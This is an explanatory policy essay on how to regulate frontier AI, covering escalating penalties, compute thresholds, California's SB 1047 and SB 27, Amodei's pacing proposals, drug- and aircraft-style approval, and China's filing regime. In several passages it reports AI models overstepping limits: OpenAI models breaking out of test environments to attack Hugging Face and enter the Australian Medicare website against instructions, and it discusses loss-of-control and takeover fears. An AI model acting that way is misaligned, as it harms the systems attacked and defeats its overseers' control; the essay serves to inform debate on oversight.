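Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an alternative to fining every breach in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator begins with advice and persuasion, because most companies will cooperate and persuasion takes few resources. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves to warnings, then penalties, and finally to stopping the business. When the company improves, the regulator eases off. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid, with most cases ending near the bottom because companies know the regulator can eventually stop their business.

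The best evidence for escalation comes from US air pollution enforcement. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied how the Environmental Protection Agency treats factories that keep breaking the rules. The agency labels them "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. An earlier version of the paper describes a Texas oil refinery that got this label in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a benzene leak. The next year, the refinery was fined twice as much as before for a small release like its earlier ones. It shed the label in 2013, after investing in better pollution controls.

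The researchers had seven years of records on inspections, fines and investments, with more than 2.5 million observations, each covering one plant for three months. They used the timing of the investments to estimate how much plants would pay to avoid further scrutiny. In a simulation without escalation, pollution damage rose by 164% when total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage at its original level, the agency would have had to impose 519% more in fines.

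This strongly supports escalating penalties, though the figures come from a simulation and not from a trial in which the agency stopped escalating them. The method also suits factories better than frontier AI developers, whose first serious violation might kill people. The agency can learn from thousands of plants, and most of their violations are small enough to allow a second chance.

Responsive regulation also requires a regulator that can tell whether a company is really cooperating. Otherwise, a company that only appears to cooperate will stay at the bottom of the pyramid indefinitely. The regulator also needs several steps between a letter and a shutdown, and companies must believe it will use them. The EU's AI Act provides these steps, but the Commission has no record yet of going beyond requests for information. Under SB 53, California has almost no options between an informal request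 and a lawsuit, and the lawsuit can win only a small penalty. The Commerce Department had the opposite problem in June, because its main tool was severe enough to take Anthropic's best models away from everyone.

### Would heavier fines make companies hide problems?

A heavier fine raises the cost of breaking the rules, but also the cost of admitting it. Suppose the company with €50 billion in turnover discovers in an internal review that somebody skipped the virus test. It would pay €1.5 billion if it confessed, whereas keeping quiet carries a 10% chance of the same fine, an expected cost of €150 million.

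The usual remedy is leniency for companies that report themselves. In EU competition law, the first member of a cartel to confess can avoid the fine entirely. Brundage and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor" that would offer a reduced penalty or immunity to AI developers that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. Certain serious or bad-faith cases would be excluded, which could remove the incentive to report the violations the public most needs to hear about. Even for a serious breach, a large guaranteed reduction would be better than none.

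The less likely a company is to get caught, the larger the reduction must be to make reporting worthwhile. A company that expects the full fine with probability *q* saves money by reporting only if the reduction is greater than 1 − *q*. If the chance is 10%, the fine must fall by more than 90%, to below €150 million. If the chance is 50%, any reduction of more than half is enough. In both cases the reduced fine can be just under the expected fine for hiding the breach, so leniency needn't make the breach much cheaper.

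The authority also has to stop companies from breaking a rule, profiting from it and then confessing. American environmental regulators base a fine on the gravity of the violation and the money the company gained from it. An AI regulator could waive the gravity part for a company that reports itself and still take back the gain. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires fines to be "dissuasive", which gives the Commission a reason to consider the gain, though it isn't listed among the factors that set the amount. The article gives credit for commitments to fix a problem but doesn't mention self-reporting.

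If a company that confesses must give up what it gained from the breach, it has a financial reason to confess only when the chance of detection is high enough. If the early release earned €208 million, confessing costs the company €208 million, while staying silent, with a 10% chance of losing €1.5 billion, costs it an expected €150 million. If the chance of detection rises to 20%, the expected cost of staying silent is €300 million, and confessing is cheaper. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will do so first. A developer that skipped a test on its own has no accomplice to fear, but an employee or an evaluator inside the company could report the breach first.

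## Should the law regulate how models are trained?

A fine can take away what a developer earned by skipping its virus test, but by then the dangerous model exists. Rules on training apply earlier. There is a strong case for requiring a developer to protect its models from theft, be able to switch them off, and test them before its own staff use them. A licence that a company must get before it trains anything is harder to justify. Whether to limit the speed of AI research depends mostly on how soon AI can do that research itself.

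### What can go wrong before release?

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another OpenAI model got into the Australian Medicare website during the company's training and evaluation runs. Neither incident involved a customer, so a rule that applies only once a product launches would not have covered either.

A model can also be stolen before it is released. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anderljung and Korinek expected attempts at theft to become more sophisticated as models grew more valuable, and wanted security standards to rise with a model's abilities. If a developer plans to publish the weights, its last chance to correct a mistake is before publication.

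Some safeguards also have to be built in during development. Anderljung and Korinek argue that developers can't simply add safety afterwards, and may have to leave certain material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They complained in 2024 that the public had more oversight of the construction of an apartment building than of a frontier model.

The newest argument for regulating training concerns models that a company may never sell. Developers already use their best models to help build the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress could accelerate sharply, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A company could then develop several generations of models without releasing any, and a law that applies only once a model is released would not cover them.

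### How do you measure a training run?

A law on training has to say which training it covers before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Computation is convenient for this because a developer plans it in advance. The usual estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only those in use.

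Take the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. So the EU presumes that a model trained with this much compute has systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model.

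An inspector can check the figure a developer reports against its hardware. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each managing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 69 days for this run. If a developer kept such a cluster busy with one model for ten weeks but reported fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the inspector would have good reason to doubt the report.

### Is computation a good guide to danger?

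Training compute is a rough guide to a model's capability, and it is becoming less reliable. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so a model trained just below a fixed threshold next year will probably be more capable than one trained just below it today. The difference may matter within months. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an assessment from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says a new model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can probably beat larger models that are several months older.

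Developers also get better results after training by letting a model work longer on a problem or running many copies together. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and none of the computation they used for the attack would count towards a training threshold.

As training computation grows, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Anderljung and Korinek cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it takes about 19 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

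These errors matter much more if a developer that crosses the threshold must stop and wait than if it only has to run tests and answer questions. In the second case, a regulator can judge the model on the results. The EU's law allows this, because a provider can argue that its model is safe despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

### What did SB 1047 require?

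Rules on training range from registration to mandatory licensing. Anderljung and Korinek wanted governments to be able to license the release of frontier models, and "potentially" their development too.

SB 1047, the bill by Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024, demanded more than registration but less than a licence. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer had to:

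- protect it against theft, misuse and tampering
- be able to shut down the training, and every copy of the model under its control
- write a safety and security protocol, including tests for whether the model could cause "critical harm", broadly meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol

No official had to approve any of this. After training, the developer had to assess the model before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. It could not do either if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

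Wiener's claim that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in is plausible. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so under the exemption OpenAI wouldn't have needed to complete that assessment first. But the duties on security and shutdown applied from the start of training, and the bill counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably raised that risk.

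Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, an unusual step for a state measure. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Besides warning of a false sense of security, he wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used a model, so strict standards would apply to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

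Newsom is right about small models, but that is a reason to cover more models, while his point about basic functions is a reason to cover fewer uses. The second point also assumes that the danger comes from the setting in which people use a model, which is true of a program that ranks job applicants but not of a model that someone steals or one that breaks out of its test environment. His request for evidence was the most reasonable of the three points in 2024, when no frontier model had done anything like that.

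### Why did AI companies ask to slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the limits he proposed in September. The first is that AI, he says, has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. The second is his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

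Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Researchers can now learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it fails. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on safety. Training and technical progress would continue, but more slowly.

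*AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk supported the call. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants stricter limits on AI, reports that heads of state issued a joint statement at the end of the month titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill in Congress whose sponsors wanted to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet department to police the industry.

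Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms for the industry, by contrast, as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed an accord at the White House that covered voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

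Amodei's critics asked why he should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may gain if everyone slows down. But Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that a slowdown would "cost them financially". Even so, the possible conflict of interest is a good reason for a legislature to set the limits rather than the companies.

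By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation too. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. He still rejects a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

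*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also limits its own speed. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than that, as Hinton's argument about competition would lead us to expect.

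### How would SB 27 slow research down?

A week later, on 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027.

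The bill would cap the share of a company's computing that it may spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also impose a waiting period that starts when the company last changes a model's weights. During that period, the company may train the model further, test it, sell it, or use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to its training methods. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period.

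From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the pace of AI progress and require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Companies would report monthly on how they divide their computing between safety, research and customers, according to Newsweek.

A calculation shows why a waiting period might work. Suppose a company takes six months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the one after it. The next five models take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, or just under a year in total. If the company must wait three months before each new model can help with the next, the four waits add a year, so the same five models take almost two years. Anthropic's current wait of 14 days would add only eight weeks.

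This overstates the delay, since the company can keep working with its older models while it waits. The halving is also invented, and physical limits such as the supply of chips would slow the process anyway. But the waiting period slows progress most when research is fastest, when people would have the least time to notice a problem. A cap on research computing takes effect sooner because it removes resources at once. Lifland and colleagues think the two measures work well together and that the bill might, quite optimistically, gain a year or so.

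Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, so the weaknesses they list deserve attention. The worst is that models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations are exempt from the waiting period. A company could do its AI research with a new model just below the threshold and never wait. They would remove or revise this exemption, and it is hard to see a good argument for keeping it.

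The waiting period also restricts the developer more than its customers. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 June and the waiting period is 90 days. It may sell the model that day to a start-up that does AI research, but its own researchers can't use it for the same work until 30 August. The wait achieves little if the start-up's discoveries reach the developer.

The cap has a different problem, which is that it limits research only as a share of a company's computing power, so a company that doubles its supply of chips can double its research and stay within the cap. Each developer would also choose its own counting method, so it could pick the one that makes its research look smallest.

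SB 27 has much heavier penalties than California's current law. A company could be fined up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day that each violation continues. The bill doesn't give the percentage yet. If it were 0.1%, a company with Anthropic's recent revenue of about $68 billion a year could owe $68 million a day. But independent checks of the monthly reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime.

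The bill may also take effect too late to serve its purpose. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027. Californian laws normally take effect the following January unless two thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks it about as likely as not that an AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and the colleagues who wrote the analysis expect this later in the year. If these forecasts are right, a law that starts in 2028 would miss the period it was meant for, but if this happens five years later than forecast, legislators have time to write a better law.

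That uncertainty divides even sympathetic readers. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have feared that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He also reports that an OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its caps on research computing. A third bill, SB 11, goes further than either and would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary halt to self-improving AI. Newsom's administration published a report in November that recommended much of what is in AB 1 and SB 27, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign them.

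### Do these rules protect the biggest companies?

Getting a licence to train takes money and time, and a large company can spare both more easily than a small one. Anderljung and Korinek accept that rules on frontier development may concentrate the market. They want governments to subsidize computing for smaller players and use antitrust law against companies that abuse their position.

Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only the frontier companies, which would be worse off than everyone else. This is a good answer as far as start-ups are concerned, but it doesn't address competition between the large companies, where SB 27's cap could have an odd effect.

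Suppose company A has a million chips and uses 40% of them for research and the rest to serve customers. Company B has 200,000 chips and few customers, so it uses 80% for research. A rule that capped research at 40% of each company's chips would leave A's 400,000 research chips untouched but force B to cut its own from 160,000 to 80,000. A's research computing would go from two and a half times B's to five times. A cap on the total amount of computing each company uses for research would avoid widening the gap, though it would restrict the leading company most, and that company would no doubt object.

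### Can a regulator judge a model that doesn't exist yet?

Nobody can test an untrained model for its ability to help make a virus. Developers can predict roughly how much a larger training run will improve a model's general performance, but particular abilities still surprise them. An official who had to decide before training whether a model would be safe would mostly be guessing, and might refuse harmless projects or approve dangerous ones.

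This is a serious objection to a licence that depends on what the future model will do, but it has little force against duties that depend on what the developer has already done. An inspector can check today whether the weights are secure, whether someone can stop the training, and who has the authority to give that order. Cities approve buildings in much the same way, by checking the plans first and then the structure as it goes up. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they or a regulator with access can test these copies and stop the training if the results look bad.

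Developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do, which is a reason to start taking precautions early rather than leave them all until the end.

### Would development move somewhere else?

A company could respond to a Californian limit by training in Texas or abroad. California can reduce this problem by applying its rule to the whole company, wherever its chips are, but the company would probably argue in court that California was trying to govern other states. A federal law would be much harder to avoid. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take both houses of Congress in January, even if the White House is unenthusiastic. Congress might also suspend the state rules before agreeing on federal ones.

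An American law still wouldn't bind a developer in China. Amodei argues that a lead gives the United States some time, and that it should keep restricting chip exports while it seeks an agreement. How long American developers can be delayed without losing that lead depends on its size. Delaying one particular use of a new model by 60 to 90 days would set a company back far less than a ban on training, because the company could sell the model in the meantime. But if AI research accelerates, three months could become a long time to fall behind, so acceleration would strengthen both the case for the limit and the case against it. Security duties don't involve this trade-off, because protecting the weights from foreign spies helps to preserve the lead.

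### Should the law regulate the company instead?

Most of the trouble with thresholds comes from applying rules to particular models. Rules could instead apply to the companies that build the models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They suggest that the rules could cover a company once it spends a certain amount on AI research and development, whatever the size of any single model.

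Bank regulators similarly look at how a bank manages its risks overall, rather than starting afresh with every loan. Many important AI precautions also apply to the whole company, such as its security against theft, its monitoring of AI agents, and a way for worried employees to reach the board. If the law regulated the company as a whole, a developer couldn't avoid these precautions by training a model more efficiently or using it only internally. A university that trained one large model to forecast the weather would not have to set up a compliance department.

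If better methods let a team of thirty train a model that can help make a virus, a rule based on company spending will miss it. Newsom feared that a rule based on size would have the same weakness. Companies can also argue about which spending counts, or move some of it to a partner. So regulation of companies needs a backup rule that covers models based on what they can do in tests.

California is already moving in this direction. Most duties under its current law depend on a company's revenue. AB 1 would replace that test with a threshold of $100 million a year in frontier research spending, and SB 27 uses a threshold of $1 billion. But SB 27 counts only spending on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company that moved its research to smaller models could fall below the threshold and escape both the cap and the waiting period.

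## Should the law regulate release and use instead?

A government that doesn't regulate training can still regulate release or use. It can make a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as a drug company must with a new medicine. Or it can let developers release models freely and regulate how people use them in fields such as medicine, hiring and policing. People often call both approaches "regulating deployment", although many supporters of regulating use firmly oppose requiring approval before release.

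There is a good case for requiring approval when a model might cause a catastrophe, and for regulating its use when it might do more ordinary harm, such as unfairly rejecting job applicants. Both approaches work poorly for models that a company keeps to itself and for models that anyone can download.

### How do medicines and aircraft get approved?

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier AI models, recounts that the liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after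 the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and required companies to run trials to prove that their drugs worked.

Fewer people died before aviation got its first rules. Brundage and colleagues note that industry leaders championed the 1926 law, which introduced some certification, because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Much stricter standards came after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956.

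A drug company studies a compound's toxicity, tests it on patients in several rounds of trials and sends all its results to the FDA, whose experts take six to ten months to decide whether to approve it. An aircraft manufacturer agrees on a set of ground and flight tests with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and performs them on prototypes. If the design passes, it gets a type certificate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes the type certificate from a production certificate, which lets the company manufacture duplicates. AI regulation would have little use for an equivalent of the production certificate, because every copy of a model is identical.

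*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process. The regulator would list the requirements for a particular model, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that the model meets each one. If satisfied with the results, the regulator would issue a certificate stating how the developer may release the model.

Under today's laws, an authority has to discover that the developer skipped the virus test. If the law required approval before release, the developer would have no result to submit and so couldn't release the model. The regulator would still need an informant or a good auditor to catch a forged result.

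| Feature | Medicine | Aircraft | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | One compound, for a stated illness | One design | Weights, plus filters and tools that the developer keeps changing |
| **Tests** | Clinical trials | Ground and flight tests against published standards | Many tests, but no agreed pass mark |
| **Burden of proof** | On the manufacturer | On the manufacturer | Could fall on the developer |
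| **After approval** | The FDA monitors side effects and can act on them | The FAA monitors safety and can order repairs | The developer can monitor and withdraw the model, unless it has published the weights |

### Where does the comparison fail?

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the stated illness. Its developer can't list everything customers will do with it or every program they will connect it to. A commentary in Fortune (2026) questions whether anyone could predict what a system would do with a tool that didn't exist when it was certified, and proposes replacing one-off certification with continuous evaluation in real use. But a regulator could do both if its approvals expired after a major change. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that AI governance documents could borrow a similar discipline from aviation, and reports that none of those it examined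 stated what would make them out of date.

The lack of an agreed pass mark is a bigger problem. Aviation has an accepted limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No major jurisdiction has settled on an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the goal of a clinical trial.

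Suppose a regulator did choose a limit, and wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one dangerous request in 100,000 gets a useful answer. If the true failure rate is *δ*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *δ*)ⁿ

If a model fails each independent test with probability *δ*, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*δ*. With *δ* at one in 100,000, the model would have to pass about 300,000 tests without a failure. A computer can run that many tests of a chatbot's answers, but nobody can run 300,000 trials in which beginners try to follow a model's instructions in a laboratory.

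Even a perfect score would be little evidence of safety against deliberate attacks. The formula assumes that dangerous requests arrive at random, but an attacker who finds a trick that works will keep using it and may share it. Aircraft engineers combine the failure rates of separate parts instead of flying a billion test hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, they should fail together only once in ten billion. A developer can also put one filter behind another, but the two may not fail independently, because the same trick may get past both.

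Approval also takes time, and a frontier model may be out of date within months. Under the earlier assumptions for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a six-month review would cost between about €380 million and €1.25 billion in profit, so a delay could do as much financial damage as a heavy fine. The loss would be smaller if every rival had to wait too, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

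These are good reasons not to copy the FDA in full, but they don't undermine its rule that the manufacturer must produce the evidence. A regulator could apply that rule to a few specific dangers without deciding whether a model is safe for every purpose.

### What did Amodei propose?

AI companies used to speak well of licensing. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, and Sam Altman told the US Senate that year that his company supported licensing requirements. But in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described a similar plan as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

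Amodei proposed the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that Anthropic was right to ask only for transparency while the risks were vague, but that they are now clear enough for binding rules. He based the plan on the FAA. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

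Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In one version, a government agency could act if it found any of the following:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
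- the outside evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, and the framework offers several options. The agency might have to go to court to impose a penalty. It might be allowed to act only on the four findings above, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could ask for quick judicial review. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary order that lapsed unless a court upheld it. The Commerce Department's letter two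 days later included none of these protections.

Despite the comparison with the FAA, this version is more like a veto than a licence. An aircraft can't carry passengers until the FAA approves it, whereas a developer could release its model unless the agency found a violation. That avoids a long queue for approval but shifts part of the burden of proof back to the government.

The protections also have a drawback. If the agency's own scientists discover that a model can help a beginner make a virus, but an independent evaluator with plenty of time and access has missed it, an agency limited to the four findings might be unable to act. Anthropic would like a government body to become able to do the evaluations itself, which would solve this problem but give officials back some of the discretion the limit was meant to remove.

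OpenAI had published a weaker proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and that policymakers would have to build much of what the proposal needed.

Critics see self-interest in Anthropic's plan. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* repeats David Sacks's charge that Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators through "fear-mongering". The post opposes FDA-style licensing but argues that secret, unexplained orders are worse, and calls for Congress to write clear standards. The plan's spending and revenue thresholds weaken the charge of capture, because they would exempt nearly every start-up. But Anthropic could still gain if the standards happened to suit its practices better than those of its large rivals.

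### How does China check AI services before launch?

China has required a check before launch since August 2023, when its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. They apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

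A company has to assess the security of its service and make two filings. One covers the algorithm and goes to the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the other covers the generative AI service and starts with the regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). An app that simply calls a model already on file needs only a local registration. Once launched, an app must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

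To file, the company has to show that its service passes a test. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more questions. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing nearly everything.

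The register has grown quickly:

| Date | Generative AI services on file |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are from Cui (2025) in *China Daily*, and the 2025 total is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figure is from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which also reports 955 registered apps. In September and October, 133 services completed filing, about two a day.

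A government can therefore check AI products in large numbers without stopping its industry. But the Chinese test mostly covers what a service tells the public. The first category on its list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from a human rights group, criticises the increasing influence of political requirements on how Chinese AI systems work. Officials can agree on a pass mark for forbidden opinions far more easily than on one for help with a biological virus, and a list of questions is much quicker to run than a laboratory trial.

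The check before launch also leaves the regulator with a lot to do afterwards. In the first phase of a 2026 clean-up campaign, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

### What is the case for regulating use?

Amodei would regulate AI models strictly but go easier on what people build with them. The FDA and its European counterpart typically take seven or eight years to approve a new drug, and he worries that the FDA will delay medicines that AI helps to discover. Supporters of regulating use want nearly the reverse. They would leave models unregulated and hold whoever misuses them responsible.

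Their best-known supporter in American politics is a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) sets out the firm's argument. Other supporters include Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online to a large audience, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI.

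Supporters of regulating use argue that harm depends on context. A model can't verify, for example, that a user who requests a restaurant review ate there. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, published by Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, praises American consumer regulators for banning fake reviews without targeting the companies that make the models. Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?* uses the same comparison and agrees that governments should regulate the finished products. Mensch, in a statement quoted by Willison (2023), points out that the programming language C isn't regulated even though people can write malware in it.

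If the danger of an AI system depends on its use, the people who understand that use should write the rules. Health regulators know what harm a misdiagnosis can do, and employment lawyers know what discrimination looks like. Many of the laws already exist. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, an American medical privacy law that predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still governs what they may do with patients' data. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* argues that regulating harm is more direct than regulating development, which it calls "a bank shot."

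Finally, research stays free, so someone with a new idea can train and publish a model without hiring a lawyer. Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), warns that if the creators of general-purpose tools were held responsible for every misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could make them. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) adds that no rule can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm. The only sure way to prevent misuse is to restrict people to a tightly controlled service, which leaves the company that runs it with the full power of the model.

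This argument is persuasive for fraud, fake reviews and hiring, where the victims can complain, the damage is limited and a court can punish the person responsible. Research on testing also supports it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that testing a model in isolation can't adequately reveal harms that arise only in particular uses. For example, a hospital's triage tool needs testing in a hospital even if the underlying model has been certified.

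The argument is weaker for catastrophes. Perault says legislators punish people who attack others with hammers and don't dictate how companies make them. But governments do control who may make and sell explosives, because punishing a bomber afterwards isn't enough. Even a16z seems to accept some of this, since its *Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* puts punishing harmful uses first but also calls for a national standard on model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

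### What do rules on use miss?

One model can serve a hospital, a bank and a software company. A speaker quoted on openparliament.ca, a record of Canada's parliament, said that nobody could count all the uses of ChatGPT and that regulating them one by one would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole". Existing laws cover many of those uses without anyone having to list them, so this objection applies mainly to new rules for each use.

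New rules of that kind can also burden far more people than rules on models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights the claim that regulating only by use often covers far more ground, even though it may sound friendlier to business. A law on AI in hiring could affect every dental practice that uses a program to sort applications for a receptionist job, while a law on frontier models affects a handful of developers.

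The businesses that use a model often can't fix it, either. If a hospital finds that its tool gives dangerous advice about children's doses, it can add a filter or change supplier, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its abilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them. In their example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, but people can generate them wherever the model is available. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions addressed what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system.

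The EU's AI Act regulates both models and their uses, with one set of duties for model providers and another for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing.

### What if the model never leaves the company?

Rules on release do not cover internal use. China's Interim Measures, for example, exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. *Certified Safe* puts unapproved deployment, including internal deployment, first among the challenges for its own scheme.

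Rules on use do no better at covering an AI laboratory's experiments, which no health or employment regulator supervises. Hacking is a crime, but laws against it generally require intent, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though the company had told them not to leave the test environment.

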